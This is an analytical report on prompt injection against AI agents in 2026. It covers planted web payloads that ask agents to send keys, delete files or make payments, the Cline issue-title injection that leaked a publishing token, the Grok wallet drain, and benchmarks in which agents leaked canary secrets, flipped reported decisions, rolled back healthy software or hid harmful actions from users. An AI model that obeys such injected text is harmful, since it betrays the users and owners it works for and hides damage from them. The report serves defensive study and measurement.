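Attacks outside research are harder to interpret than demonstrations. A malicious instruction on a web page is evidence only that somebody wrote it. An agent may never have read the page, may have ignored the instruction, or may have obeyed it without having access to anything valuable. Most of the evidence from 2026 consists of payloads like this found in public, which are weak evidence of damage. A record of an agent obeying a payload is stronger evidence, and a confirmed loss is stronger still.

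### Instructions planted on public web pages

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers first looked for stock phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the initial hits were articles and research papers about prompt injection. The researchers then used Gemini to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the document around it, and reviewed the results by hand.

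Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include particular context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Some tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and its example is a site author's experiment. Some sites carried commands to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google considered these commands unlikely to succeed.

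Google reports that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not report how many it found, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* (2026), which dates Google's post to 23 April, tells site owners that prompt injection is no longer just a lab problem. Google's own post is milder, describing attackers as experimenting and having limited sophistication, but it expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

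Forcepoint, which sells web filtering and data protection, published ten payloads from live sites. Its monitoring flagged pages with phrases much like the ones Google searched for (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). Five of the ten payloads were in HTML comments or page metadata, which browsers do not display.

| What the text asked an AI agent to do | Where it was on the page |
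|---|---|
| Send the author a secret API key | HTML comment |
| Refuse to discuss the page on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn | Hidden text |
| Open the site's administration page | HTML comment |
| Direct users to the site | Almost transparent text, one pixel high |
| Credit the site's author, suggest hiring him and keep repeating the word "cows" | Hidden text in the footer |
| Delete a directory, possibly of backups | Visible text |
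| Send $5,000 through a PayPal link | HTML comment |
| Change the content of its answer | Text hidden from view and from screen readers |
| Reply with a generic refusal | HTML comment |
| Donate through a Stripe payment link | Page metadata |

Sewani calls the PayPal instruction "a weaponized payload intended for immediate execution", because it gives the exact amount, link and steps. It could work only on an agent that can spend $5,000 without asking its user. PayPal would also know whose account the link led to, so a careful thief would be unlikely to use it. The request for an API key also included an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden text that players look for in hacking contests, so it may have been part of a puzzle. The label on the generic refusal included the words "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was meant to mislead anyone inspecting the page, but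 its author may have been joking.

He describes what the payload in each of the ten cases was meant to do, but he doesn't describe any agent that sent the money, deleted the directory or gave up a key. The cases therefore don't support his conclusion that in every one an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes".

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden instructions for any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the advert, with a claim that a compliance team had already validated it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts in one such page. Some used text of zero size, and others were encoded, translated into several languages or assembled by a script after the page had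 loaded. The attacker had numbered and labelled the methods in the code.

This author clearly wanted to make money and knew the published techniques. Unit 42 calls the page the first reported real-world attempt to get past an AI ad reviewer, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a reviewer in use.

Unit 42's other examples resemble Forcepoint's. One page told agents to buy running shoes, another to subscribe to a paid plan, and a third to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates severity by the payload author's intent, because defenders have little information about which payloads succeed. It therefore rates a single hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as "critical", even if no agent with a database ever reads it.

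The two companies' findings also overlap, so adding their cases together would count some payloads twice. Both reports include the site with the $5,000 PayPal instruction, and both describe a request for a Stripe donation in page metadata, though on different sites. Sewani argues that shared templates point to organised tooling, but they could also result from people copying each other's text or from one person owning several sites.

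None of these payloads comes with a record of an agent obeying it. Such a record would be hard to get from a scan, which shows the instruction on the page but not what an agent did next. That information is in the logs of the agent's owner or vendor.

### Injection tools for sale

Some criminals now expect to make money from injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reported on 30 July that the security company Proofpoint had seen people on closed criminal forums develop, refine and advertise tools for indirect prompt injection. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covered the same research in August, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

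An advertisement is weak evidence that a tool works, since the seller may be cheating other criminals. Still, the adverts differ as evidence from the pranks Google reported, because the sellers at least claim to be in business. A ready-made tool would also help buyers who could not write a good payload themselves, much as phishing kits helped people who could not build a fake bank website.

### How Cline's publishing token leaked

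The February 2026 compromise of the coding agent Cline reached users. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers had added a GitHub workflow that used Claude to sort new issues. The workflow ran on issues from strangers, copied each title directly into the prompt and let Claude run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month. The workflow had only limited permissions in the repository, but it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a chain of steps much like the one Worty and Madder built against Codex. An attacker would use the issue title to make Claude install a package, which would fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub would then delete the genuine files to make room, and the attacker would replace them with poisoned ones. The nightly job would load these files and expose its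 publishing tokens. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once a day, which made replacing the files this way much harder.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository, where Claude ran his command in every attempt. He denies having openly tested it on Cline's own repository, in a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of what happened next. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, investigated the same events from outside, with the help of an AI tool, by searching an archive of public GitHub activity.

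| Date in 2026 | What happened | Main account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no useful reply to this or later messages | Khan |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injection in the title, then closes it within minutes and renames it "user error" | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests a poisoned cache | Khan |
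| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token | Rizwan |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline | Khan |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every publishing token | Khan |
| 17 February | Somebody uses the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages | Rizwan |

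The issue of 28 January is the best evidence that the attacker got in through prompt injection. Bargury recovered its title after the issue was deleted. The title closely follows the wording of tests that Khan had run in his copy of the repository, which was public at the time. The nightly jobs began failing three days after the issue appeared, and the failures match a known sign of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had released.

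The token very probably leaked through prompt injection, but the three accounts don't prove it. The wording, the dates and the traces in the cache all fit this explanation, and none of the accounts offers another. However, none includes a log of Claude running the command on Cline's own runner, and Bargury could not recover the script that the command would have downloaded. Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do with an issue title but never says outright that somebody took the token this way. Khan, writing before the rogue release, called the issue workflow the most obvious path but said the first step was unclear.

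Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure, which is when the rogue release came out. If Bargury is right, the intrusion began 12 days before the disclosure, almost four weeks after Cline received Khan's report. In that case, Khan's article cannot have given the attacker the idea, although his public tests may have.

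Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws to earn rewards. The same account had just attacked a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters. This motive would explain why the package was harmless, but nobody has identified the attacker, and the person who opened the issue may not be the one who published the release. Either way, Cline had not given anyone permission to install software on its users' computers.

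### What Cline's users received

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, byte for byte, but the attacker had added one line to the package's settings that made npm install OpenClaw as well. The release stayed up for about eight hours. OpenClaw is a legitimate agent, and Rizwan states that nobody accessed or stole user data. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service.

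The number of affected machines is unknown. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software builds, counted about 4,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which repeats a company blog's headline, presents those downloads as machines. The true number could be well below 4,000, because automated builds and security scanners also download packages, and one computer may download the same package several times. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, and Rizwan gives no figure.

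Bargury objects to Cline's low severity rating for the incident. They disagree about whether to rate what the attacker did or what the attacker could have done. Users were spared because of the package the attacker chose, but the same token would have let the attacker publish a program that stole every password on a developer's computer. The nightly jobs also held tokens for Cline's extension to the code editor VS Code, which is far more widely used than the command-line version. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs. It replaced those tokens on 9 February, so if the cache poisoning worked on 31 January, the attacker could have had about nine days to use them.

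The npm token remained active because Cline's staff mistakenly believed they had revoked everything. They had checked the registry's management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. They had also compared past releases with the source code and correctly found nothing wrong, but the attacker had not yet published anything, so this check could not rule out that a stolen token still worked.

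### A crypto wallet that acted on Grok's reply

The clearest theft of money by injection outside a contest took place on 4 May 2026. Bankr runs a bot on the social network X that makes cryptocurrency transfers when users ask for them in a post. The bot automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Anyone who controlled the account could use its wallet. Because Grok replies publicly to strangers, anyone who could get it to post a transfer request could try to spend the money.

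CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts and the public transaction record. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and tagged Grok. Grok replied with a plain English translation that tagged Bankr's bot and asked it to send tokens. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and transferred three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, which CryptoSlate values at $155,000 to $200,000.

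BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which unlocked Bankr's full transfer functions. The attacker thus raised the maximum damage before sending the payload, using a gift that most owners would not expect to have that effect.

The original message was deleted and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its exact wording is uncertain, though the transfer itself is not in doubt. Bankr attributes the transfer to "a prompt-injection exploit" that made Grok issue the instruction. That description puts most of the fault on Grok, which may only have decoded a puzzle on request, but it was Bankr's bot that treated a stranger's words as the account owner's. An earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of chain, but its developers left out the block when they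 rewrote the software.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classes the event as realised harm. That label is right, unlike those in the OECD monitor's entries on ZombieAgent and on the Microsoft and Salesforce flaws.

Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds were returned. BeInCrypto estimated the total taken at $174,000, which would leave about $35,000 with the attacker. How the money came back is disputed. A group representing DRB holders called the case theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. Some reports described the rest as an informal bug bounty, though Bankr had not yet discussed it with the community. Victims who cannot identify the thief lack that leverage, so the high recovery rate is a poor guide to other wallet thefts.

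In 2024, an AI agent called Freysa lost about $47,000 in a public game. Its creators had offered the money as a prize to anyone who could talk the agent into releasing it, and one participant succeeded. The case shows that words alone could get an agent to transfer funds, but it can't be used to estimate how often criminals attack wallets outside such games.

### Breaches with other causes

In its review of May 2026, QuillAudits (2026) lists a loss of $170,000 at Bankr among thefts caused by compromised private keys. If this was a second theft, it was not a prompt injection, because someone with a wallet's private key can move the funds without using an agent. If the entry refers to the Grok transfer, it gives the wrong cause, since that attacker did not compromise the keys. Either way, adding this figure to that of the Grok transfer would overstate the losses from prompt injection.

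People have called several larger incidents prompt injection because they involved an AI company or product. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed its users' access tokens through a badly configured database. An outsider could read the tokens directly, without having to manipulate an agent. Moltbook also had a separate injection risk because its agents read posts by strangers.

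The April 2026 breach of the web hosting company Vercel began with an intrusion at the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker used the tool's access to take over the employee's work account. Like the hijacking of an agent, this attack exploited permissions granted to an AI product, but the attacker used stolen access and did not need a model to follow any instructions.

The same test applies to the credential leaks that the network security company NordLayer reported in November 2026. They should count as damage from prompt injection only if there is evidence of the injected text and of an agent acting on it. Without that evidence, they should be classed as ordinary credential theft, because a leaked password looks the same whether it came from an injected agent, a careless upload or malware on a laptop.

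Bargury found that the account behind the Cline issue had also attacked New Relic's test repository by hiding a shell command in a branch name. An ordinary script ran the name as a command, without a language model. A day later, the account put English sentences in an issue title and relied on Claude to turn them into a command. Both attacks began with text from a stranger on GitHub, but only the second was a prompt injection.

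The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Closing an open database would have protected Moltbook's tokens, whereas making models more resistant to injected text would not have helped. The count also excludes intruders who use AI as their own tool, including some who have attacked utilities.

### Why so few losses have come to light

The Cline and Grok wallet cases are few compared with the demonstrations. One explanation is that the threat is overstated. Google notes that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, that they regarded these attacks as exotic and difficult, and that hijacked systems often failed to carry out the malicious action reliably. A criminal who wants passwords can still send phishing emails, which takes no knowledge of anyone's AI assistant. The companies that publish the most alarming accounts also tend to sell protection. Forcepoint's article ends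 with a description of how its product blocks the pages, and Unit 42's opens with a list of products that do much the same.

The known losses were modest, which also fits this explanation. One attack installed an unwanted but legitimate program, and in the other the thief kept perhaps $35,000.

The other explanation is that most successful attacks go undetected or unreported. Both confirmed cases left public records that the victim could not hide, one a cryptocurrency transfer and the other a package on npm. Bargury could recover the Cline injection only because a third party archives public activity on GitHub. Corporate inboxes have no public archive, so if the same attacker had emailed a payload to an employee's assistant and deleted it afterwards, an outsider would have found no record of it.

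The Cline attacker also made the breach obvious by publishing the extra package. Without it, the only public signs would have been a few failed nightly jobs and an issue marked "user error". Khan noticed the failures because he already knew about the flaw and was checking whether someone had used it.

Scans of the web would probably have missed both attacks. The recovered issue title read like an ordinary setup instruction and contained none of the stock phrases listed by Google and Forcepoint. The Grok message was in Morse code on X, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. An attacker who has tested a payload will avoid wording that every filter catches, so a search for that wording finds a disproportionate number of jokes and clumsy experiments. Google acknowledges that its method may miss uncommon wording. Its finding that attacks were unsophisticated is sound for the pages it caught,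 but much less reliable for attackers in general.

We cannot tell from the number of confirmed cases how many attacks there were. Two known losses could be the only two successful attacks, or 1% of 200. But the share that becomes known almost certainly depends on the kind of harm, which makes the total slightly easier to estimate.

If agents were regularly sending strangers $5,000 through PayPal, some of their owners would have noticed and complained to PayPal, their bank or a newspaper, even if they could not explain the payment. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that large unauthorised payments by hijacked agents are still rare. For the same reason, cases of hijacked agents wiping a computer are probably rare too. Smaller frauds could more easily go unnoticed.

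Data theft is much easier to miss, as ShadowLeak and EchoLeak showed, and a victim who later discovers the leak may blame a stolen password. Vendors can search their own logs, but they are most likely to look for attacks that someone has already described to them. The lack of confirmed data thefts is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred.

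## Experiments that measure how often agents leak or act wrongly

In an experiment, researchers plant the secret, write the payload and record everything the agent does, so they learn of every leak, including those a real user would miss. They can also run the same attack hundreds of times and count the successes, which demonstrations on live products rarely do. But experiments are less realistic, because the secret is worthless, many of the services are imitations, and the researchers choose which payloads to test.

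### A dummy secret, recording tools and matched runs

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) uses a small test setup of this kind, in which an agent has to summarise a web page. The agent's context also contains a session token, with instructions never to show it to the user or send it anywhere except one trusted server.

The token is a canary, a dummy value that grants no access. The summary doesn't need it, so if it appears in the agent's reply or in a request to any other server, the agent has leaked it. The agent's tool for posting data to a web address is a mock that records the address and the content but sends nothing.

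Each trial has a clean run, in which the page is harmless, and a poisoned run, in which it contains a payload. The attack counts as successful only if the agent keeps the token secret in the clean run and leaks it in the poisoned one. Without the clean run, the researchers might blame the payload for a leak that would have happened anyway.

The agent makes one decision and stops. This makes the result easy to score, but it excludes attacks that take several steps and gives the agent no later chance to catch a mistake. Deciding what to do with a real token is also harder, because the agent has to send it to some servers and not to others.

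### The same theft in different words

Rahman and Kim first tested ten kinds of undisguised payload, including direct orders, hidden text and appeals to urgency, with 20 trials of each kind per model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, leaked in 19.5% of trials. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, leaked in none of its 200 trials.

They then wrote pages that presented the token as a routine technical value, such as a checksum or configuration setting, or gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of these trials, including every trial with two of the eight wordings. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 62.5%, but never with the configuration page, which had worked every time on GPT-4o.

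Rahman and Kim paraphrased the checksum page five ways and ran each version ten times on GPT-4o. The attack success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages with new pretexts, GPT-4o leaked in none of 130 trials. An attacker who can copy a working page therefore has a large advantage over one who has to invent a new one.

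The instruction to keep the token confidential made little difference. GPT-4o leaked the token in 31.9% of the disguised trials with the instruction and 38.1% without it. When an identical set of 160 trials was repeated, the rate rose from 32% to 40%, so small gaps between models in tables like these may be due to chance.

Wording also caused success rates to vary widely in Ye and colleagues' test of role confusion, which placed the same exfiltration command inside 212 different framings. Framings that claimed the text came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% for confusion. In a separate test of 100 attacks, plain injections mostly failed, but adding text that imitated the model's own reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70% on every model. None of these attacks could change after a failure, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often.

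ChatGPT leaked less often than GPT-4o accessed through OpenAI's API. Rahman and Kim put three of their disguised pages and one fake account-recovery page on the public web, gave ChatGPT a dummy secret in conversation and asked it to summarise the pages. It leaked the secret in none of the 48 valid trials, but with so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

The researchers could not tell whether a different model, a filter on web pages, a stricter system prompt or something else had protected ChatGPT. The two tests also measured different things, because GPT-4o had a tool for posting data and used it, whereas ChatGPT could fail only by printing the secret in its reply to the user. The ChatGPT test did not use a connector, such as the Gmail link that ShadowLeak exploited. The result shows that a rate measured on a bare model can greatly overstate the danger in a finished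 product, but it doesn't rule out leaks through the product's other channels.

### Phishing pages and the cost of caution

An agent can also give away a password without obeying an injected command. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would enter account details into phishing sites. It used 15 invented services, with dummy passwords and personal records, and logged what the agents submitted and where. It paired each phishing case with a legitimate one that used the genuine address.

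In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in to a named service. In the autonomous setting, the agent has the details of many accounts, and the user asks it only to sort an inbox that contains one email asking for a login. The leak rate is the share of phishing cases in which the agent disclosed at least one entry from its store of dummy data. A false refusal is a legitimate case in which the agent submitted no form.

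| Model | Leaks, directed | False refusals, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

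Opus 4.8 had an autonomous leak rate of 1.8% and a false-refusal rate of 88.3%. The low leak rate alone is not good evidence of judgement, because an agent that never submitted a form would leak nothing and have a false-refusal rate of 100%. However, the user had asked the agent to sort an inbox, not to log in anywhere, so leaving the login to the user may have been the correct behaviour.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether an agent could avoid a phishing link and instead find the genuine site to deal with the real bill or account problem the email referred to. GPT-5-mini managed this most often, in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing but never reached the genuine site.

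The leak rates combine more and less dangerous leaks. In an eighth of the phishing cases, the web address was correct but the connection was unencrypted. Opus 4.8 submitted data in 90.6% of the directed cases of this kind, against 9.4% of those with a misspelt address. That means about 29 of its roughly 80 directed leaks went to the correct address over an unencrypted connection. A thief would have to intercept the traffic to get that data, whereas a password entered at a misspelt address goes straight to whoever registered it.

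The table's rates also average over different conditions. In some cases the user sounded cautious, and in others the agent had security advice or a list of trusted addresses. With no advice, GPT-5-mini leaked in 71.9% of directed cases, compared with 45.8% in the table. The higher figure is more relevant to an owner who installs an agent without adding safety instructions.

This experiment mostly tests phishing rather than prompt injection. In the directed setting, the user passes on the bad link, and the page is disguised as someone else's. The autonomous setting is closer to indirect injection, because a stranger's email gets the agent to do something its user never requested. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages may not help much in either setting, since the fake login form requires the same information as a real one.

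### Flipped decisions and a needless rollback

Researchers can easily detect a leaked canary by searching for its text, but to detect a wrong action they have to define the right one in advance. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw, in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They ran the real agent software in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) for each task and simulated outside services such as Gmail.

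Of the 406 tasks, 100 are indirect prompt injections, in which the user makes a reasonable request about a document and the attacker controls only the document. These 100 tasks cover five kinds of injection, with 20 tasks for each.

In one kind of test, a document records a decision, such as a paper's rejection or an audit finding. Its footer contains instructions for the agent to report the opposite decision and not mention the change. If the agent complies, the user receives a confident summary saying, for example, that reviewers accepted a paper they had rejected.

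Another kind of attack exploits a conditional request. The user asks the agent to mark a software deployment as OK if it is healthy, and otherwise to roll it back to the previous version. The status report shows that the deployment is healthy, but the payload contains an instruction to act as if the health check had failed. The agent then rolls back working software. The user had deliberately given the agent permission to do this and had named the action in the request, so a check on permissions alone would not detect the attack.

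In the remaining tasks, the agent may delete a source file instead of a cache file, send a draft that the user only wanted to save, or paste a database password into a reply. Four of the five kinds do harm without exposing a credential, so a test that only checked for canaries would miss them.

Niu and colleagues fixed the payloads in advance and counted an attack as successful if the agent's output or file changes matched the attacker's target. The success rate ranged from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw and NemoClaw to 73% for Gemini 3 Flash on SeClaw. These rates pool all five kinds, so they don't show the rate for needless rollbacks alone.

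The success rate of attacks depended heavily on the software around the model. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 67% of the time on NemoClaw and 26% on SeClaw, which has more security features. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was higher on SeClaw, at 71% compared with 49% on NemoClaw. A rate reported only by model is therefore hard to apply to any particular agent.

### Competitions in which attackers can adapt

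A real attacker whose payload fails can write another. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, holds public competitions in which people do this for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that Gray Swan designed with government institutes and AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attack attempts against 13 models.

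Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause. They read the agent's response to each attempt and revised the payload before asking for a verdict. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, the attacker succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final reply.

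The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of about 19,600. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so attackers kept succeeding even against the most resistant model.

A few participants were responsible for many of the successful attacks. One participant submitted every successful version of a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With only small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 464 participants differed widely in skill, so their average result may not describe any of them well.

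*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) calls its competition the largest for indirect injection in which attackers aimed both to cause harm and to conceal it. Gray Swan (2025) reports a larger, earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and 62,000 successes. The success rate was 3.4%, and its closeness to 3.2% means little because the two competitions used different models, scenarios and definitions of success.

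Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or the available tools. Two features of the competition complicate that claim or count against it. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them weaker or stronger. The rates also exclude harmful actions that the agent disclosed, although disclosing that a file was sent doesn't undo the theft. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 gives harmful actions in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

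Those models are no longer the newest, and Gray Swan has repeated the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. Reflection tests Beam with scenarios from the competition, in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm such as data theft, data destruction and unintended payments. It is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, which should better show how well finished products resist attacks.

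The best recent developer result is from a test of Claude Code commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded. This is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the public competition, so the two results are closer than they look. The test is more reassuring if the attackers could learn from each failure than if they replayed a fixed list of attacks.

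### Why one model can have three different rates

Researchers disagree about which denominator to use when calculating a success rate. Dziemian and colleagues' data allow three denominators for the same models.

| What the rate counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
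| Selected successful attacks that worked when researchers replayed them | 2.5% | 45% |

Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attack attempts, but attackers beat it in more than a third of scenarios, so a vendor and a critic could each cite an accurate figure that supports their case. The rate per attempt helps estimate how many of a large number of untargeted payloads will work. The rate per scenario is closer to what matters when somebody is determined to misuse one particular agent.

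Neither figure can be calculated from the other. If the 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 had been spread evenly over 37 scenarios, each would have received about 324. At 0.5% per attempt, with every attempt independent, about 80% of the scenarios should have fallen at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.005)³²⁴ ≈ 0.80

The actual figure was 35%. Either the attempts clustered in certain scenarios or some scenarios were much harder than others, and probably both. Owners whose agents do work like that in the 13 weak scenarios face more danger than the 0.5% implies, and other owners may face less.

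The gap was even wider in the 2025 competition. About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, yet *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports success rates near 100% on a benchmark built from the competition's data. The 3.4% figure includes the attackers' failed attempts. The benchmark leaves most of those out because it is made of attacks that had already worked, so its success rates apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of such attacks.

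Other studies limit how many queries the attacker can make. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an automated attacker that broke 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 queries to a Gemini Flash 3.6 agent. An existing attack broke two. A higher query limit would probably raise the success rate, and counting every query as a separate attempt would lower it.

The rate for a persistent attacker measures whether a model ever fails. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes an AI agent, steered by a researcher, that tried to talk 363 models into revealing a 16-character code from their system prompts. It got the code at least once from 296 of them, or 82%. Of the rest, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so the study did not show that any model had held out. Because one success counts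 no matter how many attempts failed before it, the 82% does not measure how often a model would leak. The attacks were also direct injections, so the figure is not comparable with Opus 4.5's 0.5%, which has a different denominator and comes from a different kind of attack.

Even with the same denominator, the measured rate depends on what counts as a successful attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, reports that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised as judged by a language model, and 15.4% as judged by a set of fixed rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but a spending limit had cut its runs short, so the agent may have stopped before it would have done harm. The paper warns against taking that figure as evidence of robustness.

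An average success rate can also hide large differences between kinds of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests payloads in documents that models use to write compliance records. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, but those that tried to exfiltrate data succeeded only 2% of the time. The 2% figure is more useful than the average to a company worried about data theft, but not to one that relies on the records being correct.

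### What a success rate leaves out

The expected number of hijacks also depends on the share of emails that carry a payload, which laboratory tests don't measure. Even knowing that share, the owner could tell how often attacks succeed but not how much damage the attacks cause.

These experiments deliberately leave out the value of the secret. Rahman and Kim's token opens nothing, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues warn that a model may treat a random code differently from a secret whose meaning it can recognise. In real use, the same leak might expose a login for a recipe site or a token that publishes software to thousands of people. Ahmed and colleagues found that after submitting a password, an agent usually went on to enter identity and financial details on the next page. Their leak rate counts this as one leak, the same as a password on its own. Niu and colleagues partly account for value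 in other parts of their benchmark by giving more weight to database passwords and cloud keys than to lesser tokens. The right weights for a given firm depend on what its own keys open.

The experiments also mostly don't measure how attacks spread. Rahman and Kim's agent stops after one decision, and the agent in the 2026 competition had one turn. Neither test included a second agent to infect, an address book to mail or a build pipeline to poison. A payload that leaks one token would count as one success even if it also copied itself to 50 colleagues.

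A test that starts each task afresh cannot measure how much time or money recovery takes. When an agent in Niu and colleagues' benchmark rolls back a healthy deployment, the researchers discard the container and start the next task in a new one. At a company, the same rollback might cause a minute's interruption or a day of reconciling orders that the older version handled differently. The flipped decision could do even less harm if somebody checks the original document that afternoon, or cost the firm a lot of money if it has signed a contract by then. The benchmark scores all of these outcomes as zero, the score it gives when the attacker has fully compromised the agent.

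## Tests and official guidance for industrial plants, medicine and robots

A limited search of public incident reports and official advisories found no confirmed case in which prompt injection disrupted a physical process. One may still exist, because a plant's engineers could blame a wrong command on a faulty sensor or an operator's mistake. Tests have caused small physical effects. In one, a calendar invitation made Gemini open a window in a researcher's home. The evidence for plants, hospitals and robots consists of advice from government agencies and experiments, most of which stop short of physical harm.

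### How injected text could reach a machine

Engineers often use a scheme called the Purdue Model to divide a plant's computers into levels. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) used the model to show where operators are likely to use AI.

| Level | What is there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes or analyse data exported from the plant |
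| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance, advising operators |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Spotting early signs of faults |
| 1 | Controllers for individual machines | Small models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None, but these devices supply the data |

Level 2 includes SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software operators use to watch and adjust a process. Many level 1 controllers are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that might switch a pump on or hold a pressure steady.

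Most of the AI at the lower levels makes predictions from sensor readings. False readings can make those predictions wrong, but this AI doesn't follow written instructions. In a plant arranged like this, injected text therefore enters through the business network, and its effects have to travel down to the machines.

Suppose a water utility has an agent that summarises suppliers' emails, and one email contains injected instructions. If the agent is also connected to the utility's SCADA system, the hijacked agent can send commands to a pump directly. If not, it might leak a remote-access password, which the attacker would then have to use themselves. It could also put a wrong setting in a maintenance summary, and an engineer might type that setting into the control system, even if that system's network is physically separate from the agent's.

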